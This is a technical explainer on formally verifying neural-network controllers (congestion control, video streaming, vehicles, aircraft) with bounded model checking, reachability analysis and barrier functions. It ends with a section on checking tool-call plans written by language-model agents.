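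### Two cases for every unit

In each copy, the unit is either on (8 − d is above 0) or off. Each case determines whether the car brakes and leaves the solver only simple arithmetic. With k copies there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, or 1,024 for ten steps. (The max in the speed rule splits into two cases in the same way.) A network with n units has up to 2ⁿᵏ combinations over k steps. For 48 units and five copies, that is more than 10⁷².

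The car's gap never grows, so once the unit is on, it stays on. Therefore, only four of the eight combinations are possible over three steps: off-off-off, off-off-on, off-on-on and on-on-on.

A solver can rule out many combinations by calculating the range of each value. Suppose the car starts at a gap of 12 to 15 with a speed of 0 to 3.

| Step | Range of d | Range of 8 − d | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
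| 0 | 12 to 15 | −7 to −4 | off |
| 1 | 9 to 15 | −7 to −1 | off |
| 2 | 6 to 15 | −7 to 2 | undecided |

The solver can replace the first two units with 0, so it has two cases to consider instead of eight. Each case also narrows the other ranges. For example, if the third unit is on, the gap at step 2 is 6 or 7, which is possible only if the car started at speed 3 with a gap of 12 or 13.

Several of the projects below use Marabou, a solver for neural networks that combines such ranges with case analysis. Marabou assumes that an undecided unit is on and works out the consequences with linear arithmetic, then does the same assuming the unit is off. If one assumption leads to a contradiction, Marabou can discard every combination that includes that assumption. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) explains that Marabou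 can also divide a problem into independent parts and solve them in parallel.

Another solver, alpha-beta-CROWN, can avoid deciding whether each unit is on or off. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it bounds the output of each undecided unit between two straight lines. For example, when the input x is between −7 and 2, the output of ReLU is at least 0 and at most 2(x + 7)/9. If these rough limits exclude a bad result, the solver is done. If not, it divides the network's input range into smaller pieces, in which more units are definitely on or off and the lines fit the others more closely. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at once.

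### whiRL and the Aurora congestion controller

Solvers like Marabou were built to check a single decision by determining whether some input meets condition P and produces an output that meets condition Q. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues used Marabou to build whiRL, a bounded model checker, in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021). It followed an earlier paper by Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. To check a sequence of decisions, whiRL places k copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. P then requires the first input to be an initial state and each later input to be a possible successor of the one before. Q requires a bad state to occur. In whiRL, k counts states rather than the steps between them, so k = 1 means a single decision.

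One system the team checked was Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Sending too fast causes data to be lost or delayed, and sending too slowly leaves capacity unused. Aurora's 30 inputs are three measurements for each of its last ten decisions: whether delays are rising, how long they are compared with the shortest so far, and how much data was sent for each unit that arrived. A single layer of 48 ReLU units leads to one output. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

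In the formal model, a state is an input to the network together with the resulting output. Every state is an initial state, because Aurora should handle any situation. The transition relation is a sliding window: the three oldest measurements drop out, the others move back by one place, and three new ones come in. Two consecutive inputs therefore share 27 of their 30 numbers. This overlap makes the search much smaller, since a sequence of five inputs contains only 42 separate numbers instead of 150.

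The new measurements depend on traffic all over the internet, so the model places few constraints on them. A counterexample may therefore be a false alarm, as in the PowerPC study.

Eliyahu and colleagues looked at "excellent" conditions, with minimal delay and no loss, and "poor" ones, in which the computer sends at least twice as much data as arrives. Conditions count as excellent or poor only if all ten remembered measurements fit the description. The table also includes results from whiRL 2.0, a later version that can prove properties.

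| Requirement | whiRL 1.0 | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | violation at k = 2 | proved at k = 2 |
| Poor conditions: eventually lower the rate | no violation up to k = 8 | proved at k = 5 |
| Poor conditions: lower the rate at the next decision | violation at k = 1 | weaker version proved |

The search for violations of the second requirement took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours for k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 it reached the 24-hour limit. The first version of whiRL could not turn such a search into a proof, and it looked only for violations that end in a loop. Aurora's inputs are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states, and a run could avoid every good state forever without visiting any state twice.

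### Proofs with whiRL 2.0

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. Starting at k = 1, the tool searches for a violation and then tries the inductive step, increasing k until it finds a counterexample or a proof, or runs out of time.

For a liveness property, the inductive step looks for k states in a row that are not good, starting anywhere:

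T(s₁, s₂) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬good(s₁) ∧ ... ∧ ¬good(sₖ).

If this formula has no solution, any k consecutive states of a run include a good state. This rules out violations with and without loops. It is also a stronger guarantee than "eventually", because it limits the wait for a good state.

The proof for poor conditions succeeded at k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. It shows that while conditions remain poor, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate. The proof for excellent conditions succeeded at k = 2 within seconds, which would mean that at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate.

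This second proof conflicts with an earlier counterexample that Eliyahu and colleagues reported to the same requirement, also at k = 2. In that counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. The two results cannot both be correct for the same network and the same definition of "excellent". Neither paper explains the difference, so the proof for poor conditions is the more reliable of the two proofs.

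The results also concern a modified Aurora. The original network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that Marabou did not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and trained the network again. The new version earned similar rewards, but its weights are different, so a proof about it does not apply to the original.

### Finding a weaker property that holds

Aurora should lower its rate immediately when conditions are poor, but whiRL 1.0 found a case in which Aurora leaves the rate unchanged despite high and fluctuating losses. An engineer cannot judge from a single counterexample how bad the problem is. whiRL 2.0 therefore looks for the strongest similar statement that is true, which Amir and colleagues called the "2nd best" behavior in a talk on the tool.

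A binary search finds the range of sending ratios (the amount of data sent for each unit that arrives) over which Aurora always lowers its rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the user is interested in ratios up to 17. The solver first finds a violation between 1 and 17, then another when it tries only the upper half, from 9 to 17. It finds none between 13 and 17, so it widens the range to 11 to 17 and then to 10 to 17, again finding none. This proves that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten ratios lie between 10 and 17. The real search took a few seconds.

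The search can also vary the bound on the output. Aurora should never lower its rate under excellent conditions, but it sometimes does. whiRL 2.0 keeps the input ranges fixed and searches for a number b such that Aurora never lowers its rate by b or more. This search also took seconds. The value of b depends on how narrowly the user defines excellent conditions.

Amir and colleagues call these statements invariants. Each one describes a single decision and covers every history within the given ranges, so proving it requires only one copy of the network and no induction.

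The team also trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards, and compared where they failed. In some versions, violations occurred only if the highest of the ten sending ratios was at least twice the lowest. In others, only the size of the ratios mattered. Controllers with similar training rewards can therefore fail under different conditions.

### A video streamer and a job scheduler

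Pensieve chooses the resolution for each four-second piece of an online video. It should not stay at the lowest resolution for the whole video when the connection is fast. whiRL 1.0 found violations of this requirement for every k from 2 to 8. In each violation, Pensieve downloads every piece after the first at the lowest resolution. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward function is the cause, because it heavily penalizes pauses in playback and so encourages caution.

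Pensieve should avoid high resolutions when the connection is slow. The first version of whiRL found no violation up to k = 8, and whiRL 2.0 proved the property at k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The proof assumes that each piece takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The formal requirement is also weaker than the informal one, because it rules out only the highest of Pensieve's six resolutions.

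DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting computing jobs. When no resources are free, it should wait, but whiRL 1.0 found cases in which it tries to start a job anyway. Amir and colleagues then let the inputs that describe the cluster's current load take any value, and proved within seconds that DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting if all five jobs in the queue are identical. The counterexamples were therefore typical of its behavior.

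Leaving the load free produced a general explanation of a fault that the earlier search had shown only in individual cases. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists other approaches to this problem, including methods that count a network's unsafe inputs.

Some real systems have rules that override the network in certain situations. The whiRL studies checked the networks without such rules, so a violation does not always mean that the whole system would fail. Engineers could add the rules to the transition relation and check them together with the network.

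### Environments with several possible responses

An environment is nondeterministic if it can respond to the same decision in more than one way. The truck is an example, because it may roll back by 0 or 1 unit in any step. Over ten steps it can move in 1,024 ways, and each may combine with a different pattern of the network's neurons being on or off. The formula covers them all with only one free variable per step.

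*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2022), by Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues, shows that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system of this kind will ever reach a given state. Lomuscio and colleagues therefore check requirements with a fixed time limit, such as "whatever the truck does, the car does not crash within ten steps". They translate each requirement into linear constraints with an extra variable for every ReLU unit, set to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. An optimization program then searches for a solution.

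*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends this work to networks that remember earlier inputs and to temporal formulas without a time limit. It searches for a run that ends in a loop to refute a formula, or for an invariant to prove it. No method can succeed on all such systems, but a proof is still possible for many of them.

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) describes a way to run a bounded check without copying the network for each step. The method calculates the exact set of possible results after each step and uses it as the starting point for the next. On three neural controllers, it could be much faster than Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor. For a pendulum, it found a counterexample at step 51 after about 30 minutes. But a pendulum can be described by two numbers, its angle and speed, so these sets are much simpler than they would be for Aurora's 30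 inputs.

### Using the checks during training

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a tool that makes these methods easier to reuse. The user writes the property and the environment model in a short script, and Reinfier passes the resulting problem to Marabou or one of two other verifiers. It can search for violations up to a given depth, as whiRL does.

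Reinfier also looks for breakpoints, the values at which the verifier's result changes. Suppose a network's output should be above 0 for every positive input. The check fails, but Reinfier finds that the output is always above −5. After more training, it is always above −2. The network still violates the property but is closer to satisfying it. A companion program, Reintrainer, uses the remaining gap to adjust the reward for the next round of training, and repeats this until the verifier can prove every property.

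Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six standard control tasks with seven networks. After ordinary training, four of the seven violated the required property. After training with Reintrainer, all seven satisfied it, and their average rewards were at least as high as before.

The largest network had layers of 300 and 400 units, far more than Aurora's 48. However, its property concerned single decisions. It required a controller that swings a pendulum upright not to apply a large force near the top. Properties of whole runs, such as staying in a safe region, were checked on networks with at most three layers of 200 units. Reinfier also needs the user to supply a model of the environment, and it cannot handle networks that make random choices over several steps.

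Checks during training can also show which requirements a network is learning. Eliyahu and colleagues found that Aurora satisfied the same properties after one round of training as it did at the end, and never learned the others. Zangooei and colleagues found that Pensieve generally had fewer violations as training continued, but some properties that had held at one stage failed later. An engineer who keeps training a network therefore has to repeat the proofs.

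### What recent verifiers can handle

In 2021, whiRL's users had to replace smooth activation functions with ReLU. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN now accepts many other activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, and the convolution layers common in image processing. It can also treat the network and the equations of motion as one calculation, so users do not have to express the environment as linear constraints.

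Before it attempts a proof, alpha-beta-CROWN searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and gradually changing each one to bring the network's output closer to violating the property. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on the output over the full range of inputs, and it divides the range only if those bounds are too loose. Many easy properties are settled before the range has to be divided.

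Zangooei and colleagues tested the limits of recent verifiers on networks like those in the whiRL studies. They used two copies of a network, as in an unrolling with k = 2, but gave the second copy a slightly altered version of the first copy's input instead of the next state. They could then ask, for example, whether a small measurement error can ever make Aurora lower its rate when it should raise it.

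The tested version of Aurora had nine inputs and layers of 128 units. Marabou, alpha-beta-CROWN and Gurobi, a general optimization program, each had ten minutes per query. When each input was limited to the middle 70 percent of its range, all three verifiers proved all three properties. Over the full range, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time, while Gurobi found violations of all three properties.

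Restricting each of the nine inputs to 70 percent of its range leaves only 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of the space of possible inputs. The proofs therefore do not cover situations in which even one measurement is near the end of its range, and these situations often matter most for safety.

Another neural network in the study divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In one counterexample, changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one group's share from 3 units of capacity to 29. Traffic was light at the time, so an ordinary test under heavy load would have missed the problem.

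No single verifier was best. For the larger of two Pensieve networks, which has about 103,000 weights and constants, about 60 percent of the answers came from only one of the two verifiers that could process it. Engineers can therefore get more answers by running several verifiers at once.

If each decision a neural network makes satisfies a property for every input in a region, the property also holds throughout any run that stays in that region, however long, so checking it requires no unrolling. By contrast, a property such as "the car never hits the truck" depends on the combined effect of successive decisions. A verifier's results on single decisions therefore do not show how many steps of a closed loop it could handle.

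### Small networks and camera images

These networks are tiny, and experts chose their inputs by hand. Eliyahu and colleagues list 13 learned systems for computers and computer networks, and those with a fixed size have between 20 and about 1,500 units. They selected this field because its neural networks were small enough to check. A car that steers by camera needs a much larger network, because it has to find a truck in an image before it can decide whether to brake.

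One reply is that small networks are often good enough. When Zangooei and colleagues halved the width of Pensieve's layers, its rewards during training were nearly the same, and the verifiers left about 45 percent fewer queries unanswered. Adding a layer to one of the radio networks led to more violations. Engineers who plan to verify a network can therefore choose a smaller one, sometimes with little loss of performance. But this works only if a few measurements contain all the information the network needs.

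Camera images present another obstacle besides size. DeepRM's input is also a kind of picture, a grid of at least 2,400 cells that shows which processors and memory are in use and what each waiting job needs. Every cell has a known meaning, so Eliyahu and colleagues could describe how the grid changes when a job starts. Pixels in a camera image have no fixed meaning. To check a camera-driven car, the formula would have to specify what the image looks like when the truck is 7 units away, and how it changes when the car moves 3 units closer, in any weather and light. If the engineer leaves the pixels free instead, the solver can choose images that no camera would produce, and the check will report crashes that cannot happen.

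Support for convolution layers lets a verifier test whether small changes to one image can alter the network's output. It does not solve this problem, because the test does not cover other images or the sequence of images during a drive.

A more practical approach is to divide the system in two. One network estimates the gap from the image, and a second, smaller one decides whether to brake. The bounded check then covers only the second network and treats the estimate as a free input that may differ from the true gap by a limited amount.

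Suppose the estimate m can be wrong by one unit in either direction, and the car brakes when ReLU(8 − m) is above 0. The solver finds a crash that starts at a gap of 10 and speed 3:

(10,3), (7,3), (4,3), (1,2), (−1,1).

At a gap of 7, the estimate m is 8, so the car brakes one step too late. If the car instead brakes when ReLU(11 − m) is above 0, it always brakes at a true gap of 9 or less. The invariant for the controller that brakes at 9 then proves that the car is safe from every state in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance.

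This proof applies only if the estimate is never wrong by more than one unit. Engineers can measure the error on test images, but they cannot test every image the camera might record. If the first network fails to detect a white truck against a bright sky and reports an empty road, the second network will not brake, and the proof does not apply.

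## Neural controllers of moving vehicles over a fixed time

The car in the earlier examples moves in a straight line, so its next gap follows from one subtraction. A vehicle that can turn has at least a position (x, y), a heading angle θ and a speed v, and its position changes according to

dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ.

Linear arithmetic was enough for whiRL's checks of the congestion controller Aurora, but it cannot express a cosine or the product of two variables. Exact methods for products are very slow, and no algorithm can decide all formulas that contain the sine function, as Gao, Avigad and Clarke point out in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012). Tools for moving vehicles therefore calculate with ranges of numbers and keep track of the error. A proof of safety remains reliable, but a reported fault may be a false alarm, and the growing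 error limits how long a period the tools can check.

### Hybrid systems and delta-satisfiability

Many vehicles combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as the switch from cruising to braking. A hybrid system is a model that includes both. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a bouncing ball with two modes, falling and rising. In each mode, differential equations describe the ball's height and speed. When the height reaches 0, the ball switches to rising and keeps a fixed fraction of its speed. When the speed reaches 0, it starts to fall again.

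A bounded check of such a system must limit both the number of mode changes, k, and the time spent in each mode. The unrolled formula has one copy of the motion equations for each of the k + 1 periods separated by those changes. Even with both limits, the exact problem is undecidable for some simple classes of hybrid systems.

A braking car illustrates the difficulty. It is moving at 20 meters per second and is 40.01 meters from a stationary truck when it starts to brake, and it slows by 5 meters per second every second. After t seconds of braking, the gap in meters is 40.01 − 20t + 2.5t². The car stops after 4 seconds, one centimeter from the truck.

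The solver dReal searches for a crash by combining a SAT solver with a procedure that repeatedly splits the range of one variable in two, as *Instrumenting an SMT Solver to Solve Hybrid Network Reachability Problems* (2016) describes. For t between 0 and 2, the term 20t is at most 40 and 2.5t² is at least 0, so the gap is at least 0.01 and the solver can discard this range. For t between 2 and 4, the same calculation shows only that the gap is at least −29.99, so the solver has to split again. Close to t = 4, it can rule out a crash only on pieces shorter than about half a millisecond. A smaller margin would require even shorter pieces.

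dReal avoids endless splitting by allowing an error δ, which the user chooses. A formula is delta-satisfiable if it has a solution once every equation and inequality in it may be off by up to δ. The equation x = 0, for example, becomes |x| ≤ δ. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the original formula has no solution, and the system is safe within the limits. If it answers "delta-satisfiable", only the loosened formula is sure to have one.

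Sometimes both answers are correct, and the solver may give either. With δ = 10 centimeters, a gap of 10 centimeters or less counts as a crash, so the solver may report a crash for the car that stops a centimeter short. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) describes this overlap as a source of false alarms. With δ = 1 millimeter, the loosened formula has no solution either, so the solver must answer "unsatisfiable".

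This change makes the problem decidable for variables with limited ranges, even with sines and differential equations. Gao, Avigad and Clarke also argue that it makes practical sense, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. This argument is convincing for the braking car, but the error applies to each equation separately. With δ = 1 centimeter, the ball may bounce a centimeter above the floor every time, so after many bounces its path can differ from any real one by more than δ.

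dReach, the tool that Gao, Kong and colleagues built on dReal, accordingly reports a system as either safe within the limits or "δ-unsafe". iSAT3, another solver that splits ranges, can answer "maybe unsafe". According to *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA* (2018), it then gives a lower and an upper limit for each variable instead of one definite run.

### Enclosing every possible state

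Most tools for neural controllers use set-based reachability. They calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle can be in after one step, and start the next step from that set. These sets have a simple shape, such as a box with one range for each variable, and usually contain some states the vehicle cannot be in at that step, whereas the sets in a BDD search are exact.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck, with an initial gap of 8 to 12 and an initial speed of 3. At each step the gap shrinks by the current speed, and the controller sets the next speed to half the current gap.

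| | True gap | Gap in the box | Speed in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 | 3 |
| After step 1 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| After step 2 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 5 | 2.5 to 4.5 |

After step 1, both ranges are exact, but the box also contains a car with a gap of 5 and a speed of 6. No such car exists, because a car with a gap of 5 started at 8 and so has a speed of 4. The box does not record how gap and speed are related, so step 2 combines the smallest gap with the highest speed. The result overlaps the unsafe set, although every real car is at least 1 unit from the truck. A box that did not overlap the unsafe set would have proved the car safe, but the overlap does not settle whether it is.

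The extra states have successors too, so the error tends to grow with every step. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automatic drug dosing, gives this as the reason such tools cannot provide guarantees for unlimited time.

Other shapes preserve more of the links. A Taylor model describes each variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus a range for the error. In the example, the gap after two steps is d₀/2 − 3, where d₀ is the starting gap, and the error is 0. For a turning vehicle, a polynomial can only approximate the cosine, so the error is no longer 0 and its range usually widens over time.

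### One formula for both steps

Bounded model checking keeps the link by putting both steps into one formula:

(8 ≤ d₀ ≤ 12) ∧ (d₁ = d₀ − 3) ∧ (v₁ = d₀/2) ∧ (d₂ = d₁ − v₁) ∧ (d₂ ≤ 0).

Both d₁ and v₁ depend on the same d₀, so d₂ = d₀/2 − 3. A crash would require a starting gap of 6 or less, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

As with whiRL, the formula grows with every step, and a network with 500 ReLU units has up to 25,000 on-or-off choices over 50 steps. For a turning vehicle, tools also bound the cosine above and below with straight-line pieces, which adds choices and can bring back false alarms. Many tools therefore solve a few steps jointly, enclose the resulting states in a box and continue from that box.

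Researchers can also split the starting set, a method called branch-and-bound. For starting gaps from 10 to 12, the boxes give a final gap of 1 to 4, which is safe. For starting gaps from 8 to 10, they give 0 to 3, which still includes contact with the truck. Splitting this half again gives final gaps of 0.5 to 2 and 1 to 2.5, so three pieces are enough for a proof.

### Cars, aircraft and drones

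*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calculates both forward and backward in time. For a unicycle car, a simple model with a position, a heading and a speed, FABRIC encloses the states reachable in the first 47 steps. It then works backward 3 steps from the unsafe states, enclosing all states that might lead to them. If no forward set overlaps the unsafe states and the last forward set doesn't overlap the backward sets either, the car is safe for all 50 steps, or 10 seconds. A second backward calculation shows that the car reaches its goal.

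Forward analysis alone took 1,158 to 2,928 seconds for three unicycle networks. FABRIC took 521 to 793 seconds for both proofs, making it two to four times as fast. The other main benchmark was a controller that turns an aircraft to a desired attitude (its orientation in space). There, FABRIC proved the safety requirement faster than forward analysis but took up to twice as long to prove both requirements. Those proofs took three to four hours and covered one second of flight.

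*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It can split the range of a neuron's input, or the range of a state variable at the start or at any later step. On the unicycle, an initial pass left only 7 on-or-off choices undecided. Most of the error came from the motion equations, and CLIPPER did not need to split a neuron's input range on any of the standard benchmarks.

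In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), Le, McCandless and colleagues studied controllers that solve a small optimization problem at each step instead of using a trained network. The program improves a planned sequence of commands by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the commands to lower an objective function. For a drone that does this five times per control step, the analysis has to follow 250 adjustments over 50 steps. For a cart that balances a pole, the formula for adjusting a single command has more than 31,000 terms.

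| System and method | Steps | Time covered | Controller | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, FABRIC | 50 | 10 s | 1 layer of 250 to 1,000 units | 521 to 793 s |
| Unicycle, CLIPPER | 50 | 10 s | 1 layer of 500 units | 79 s |
| Aircraft attitude, FABRIC | 10 | 1 s | 3 layers of 32 to 128 units | 10,808 to 14,841 s |
| Aircraft attitude, CLIPPER | 30 | 3 s | 3 layers of 64 units | 3.5 s |
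| Drone in two dimensions, Le and colleagues | 50 | 5 s | optimization | 4,237 s |
| Cart and pole, Le and colleagues | 50 | 5 s | optimization | 19,570 s |

The FABRIC and CLIPPER times are not directly comparable, because the requirements differ and the attitude controllers use different activation functions. CLIPPER's own comparison used the same models for every tool. On the unicycle, two earlier tools that encode all steps as an optimization problem took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA took 13 seconds. It uses more flexible shapes than boxes, which fit poorly around a set of states that rotates as the car turns. But CORA's result for the aircraft's attitude was inconclusive, as were the results of every tool for a drone with 12 state variables.

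Checking time also depends on how the controller was trained. In a benchmark where a robot must avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds, CLIPPER took 865 seconds to check an ordinary network and 106 seconds for one trained to resist disturbances.

These proofs cover very small sets of starting states. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading and speed fixed to within 0.01. Covering the 24-by-24 area in FABRIC's model would take about 230,000 such squares, even for one heading and one speed. The drone's starting position varies by only 0.02 millimeters in each direction. The FABRIC and CLIPPER models also move the vehicle in discrete steps. The unicycle moves about 0.3 units in its first step, and the proof does not cover the positions in between.

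CLIPPER's developers also tested an emergency braking system that works from camera images. A second network generates an image from the distance to the obstacle, with small random variations, so a solver can include the image in its calculations. The proof covers only images that this network can produce. In an earlier study, Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and unrolled the system for up to three control steps of 0.05 seconds each. For 3,868 cells, they could neither prove safety nor find a crash. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of them required only a simple limit on how far the car can roll without braking, with no analysis of the network.

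### Barrier functions

An inductive invariant has no time limit, and control engineers use a similar idea for continuous motion. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define a control barrier function B that assigns a number to each state. Every state with B ≥ 0 must be safe, and in each of these states some permitted command must keep B from falling too fast:

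dB/dt ≥ −α(B).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so B can no longer fall once it reaches 0.

For the car that can brake at 5 meters per second squared, B can be the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/10. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. With α(B) = B, a car at 20 meters per second does not have to brake at a gap of 60 meters, where B is 20. If it is still going that fast at 50 meters, it has to brake at 2.5 meters per second squared or more, and at 40 meters it has to brake fully. A car that follows this rule never hits the parked truck, however long it drives.

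*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a version that extends barrier functions as k-induction extends induction, and states that a system is safe exactly when such a function exists. Finding one is difficult. Stopping distance is an obvious choice for a car on a straight road, but for more complicated motion, engineers often train a second neural network to serve as B and then have to prove that it meets the conditions.

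Vertovec and colleagues made this proof much faster by enclosing B and its rate of change between linear functions. For one network with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 for dReal. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. But the running time depends heavily on the system being controlled. For another network with two layers of 64 units, the method examined three million regions and took 36 minutes.

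A control barrier function shows that a safe command exists, but the neural controller may output a different one. Engineers can add a filter that solves a small optimization problem at each step and corrects the command when necessary. *Vancomycert* also describes VerSAILLE, which starts from a rule already proved safe for unlimited time and derives a condition on the network's individual decisions. Any network that meets this condition inherits the guarantee. Its developers demonstrated VerSAILLE on systems that prevent collisions between aircraft.

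*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) argues that barrier functions are hard to construct and that a command satisfying the barrier condition may not always exist, which can lead to accidents. Its alternative method calculates the states from which the worst combination of disturbances and sensor errors could cause a failure. The method handles general nonlinear motion, but only over a fixed time. Such methods usually work on a grid of states, which becomes very large as the number of variables grows.

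If the road becomes icy and the car can brake at only 2 meters per second squared, its stopping distance from 20 meters per second rises from 40 to 100 meters, and the old B is wrong. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes how to repair a barrier function after conditions change.

### Whether a few seconds are enough

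Ten seconds is less than 0.3 percent of an hour's drive, but some maneuvers take less time than that. The braking car stops after 4 seconds, so a 5-second check covers the whole maneuver. In another benchmark, a car follows another that brakes abruptly. CLIPPER proved in half a second that the follower keeps its required distance for 5 seconds from any starting gap between 79 and 100. Both cars are still moving at the end of the 5 seconds, and the proof does not cover what happens afterward.

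If every run covered by a fixed-time proof ends inside the set of starting states, the proof applies again from there, and the vehicle is safe for as long as the model holds. This could work for a car that keeps returning to the center of its lane. The unicycle starts far from its goal and ends near it, so its proof cannot be repeated this way.

Another option is to check while driving, as the robot with the laser scanner did, and to start a new check every few seconds. Each check has to finish well before the period it covers ends. The check of the following car took half a second, which would be fast enough. For the aircraft's attitude, the fastest tool took 2.4 seconds to cover 3 seconds, which leaves little time to react. The unicycle check took longer than the 10 seconds it covered, even with CORA. These times come from a desktop computer with a graphics processor.

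The vehicle also needs something safe to do when a check fails. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design in which a monitor can switch from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one. Each check would have to show that the vehicle stays safe until the next possible switch and ends in a state from which the simpler controller can keep it safe, such as one with B ≥ 0. Only the simpler controller would need a proof without a time limit, since proofs for the learned controller would have to cover only a few seconds at a time.

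## Plans written by language models

A language-model agent is a language model that can call software tools. Given the request "send Ms. Ito her file", it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next tool. Some calls, such as sending an email or canceling a flight, are hard to reverse, so engineers want to check them before the tool runs.

Bounded model checkers cannot check a language model's plans by unrolling the model itself, as whiRL does with Aurora. The smallest text generator run on a Raspberry Pi in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) has about 500 million parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as the larger Pensieve network. A language model also runs once for every word fragment it writes, so the formula would need another copy of the network for each fragment. Someone would also have to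 define in logic what the text means, as with the pixels of a camera image.

Engineers check the plan a language model writes, the workflow in which it operates, or each tool call it proposes, and leave the network itself out of the formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of these approaches. AgentVerify, one of the systems it describes, places the language model inside a finite-state machine and allows it to make any available choice at any time. A proof then holds for every choice the model could make, just as a proof about a circuit with free inputs holds for every input.

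### A plan with four tool calls

Suppose an office agent writes this plan for sending a customer file:

```
file = find_file(customer)
if file.confidential:
    ask_approval(file)
send_file(file, customer)
write_log(file)
```

The office has the rule "no customer file is sent before approval". To check the plan, an engineer needs four state variables: the position in the plan, whether the file is marked confidential (c), whether a manager has approved it (a), and whether the agent has sent it (s). At the start, a and s are false.

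| Position | Condition | Tool call | Next position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | find_file | 1 | c becomes true or false |
| 1 | c is true | ask_approval | 2 | a becomes true |
| 1 | c is false | send_file | 3 | s becomes true |
| 2 | | send_file | 3 | s becomes true |
| 3 | | write_log | 4 | |

At position 4 the plan is over and the state repeats. A state is bad if s is true and a is false. The solver finds no bad state up to k = 1. At k = 2 it finds a run in which find_file returns a file not marked confidential and the agent sends it at once. Under the plan, the agent asks for approval only when the file is marked confidential, but the rule covers every customer file.

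If the agent removes the condition, every run consists of the same four calls, so a check up to k = 4 is a full proof. For any plan without loops, the length of the longest path is a completeness threshold.

The proof depends on the table row where `ask_approval` makes `a` true. If the real tool returns as soon as the request reaches the manager's inbox, the agent will send the file before anyone has approved it.

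### Translating plans for a model checker

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models write the transition systems, a job that a person did in the office example. They used a simplified task from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems described in English. The task was only to decide whether a plan is valid. Given one worked example, the language model had to turn each plan into a state machine for the model checker NuSMV and write the goal as a temporal formula of the form F(goal). The state machine had a Boolean variable for each fact and a counter for the current action.

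| Model | No verdict | Accuracy where there was a verdict | Accuracy when the model judged the plan directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.61% | 52.06% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.59% |

"No verdict" means that NuSMV could not process the translation, and the accuracy figures exclude these cases. If they are counted as failures, GPT-5's translations led to the right answer for about 89 percent of all plans and GPT-4o's for about 34 percent. Most of GPT-5's errors were false alarms, with the check rejecting about 7 percent of the valid plans that received a verdict. More than 99 percent of the plans that passed were valid.

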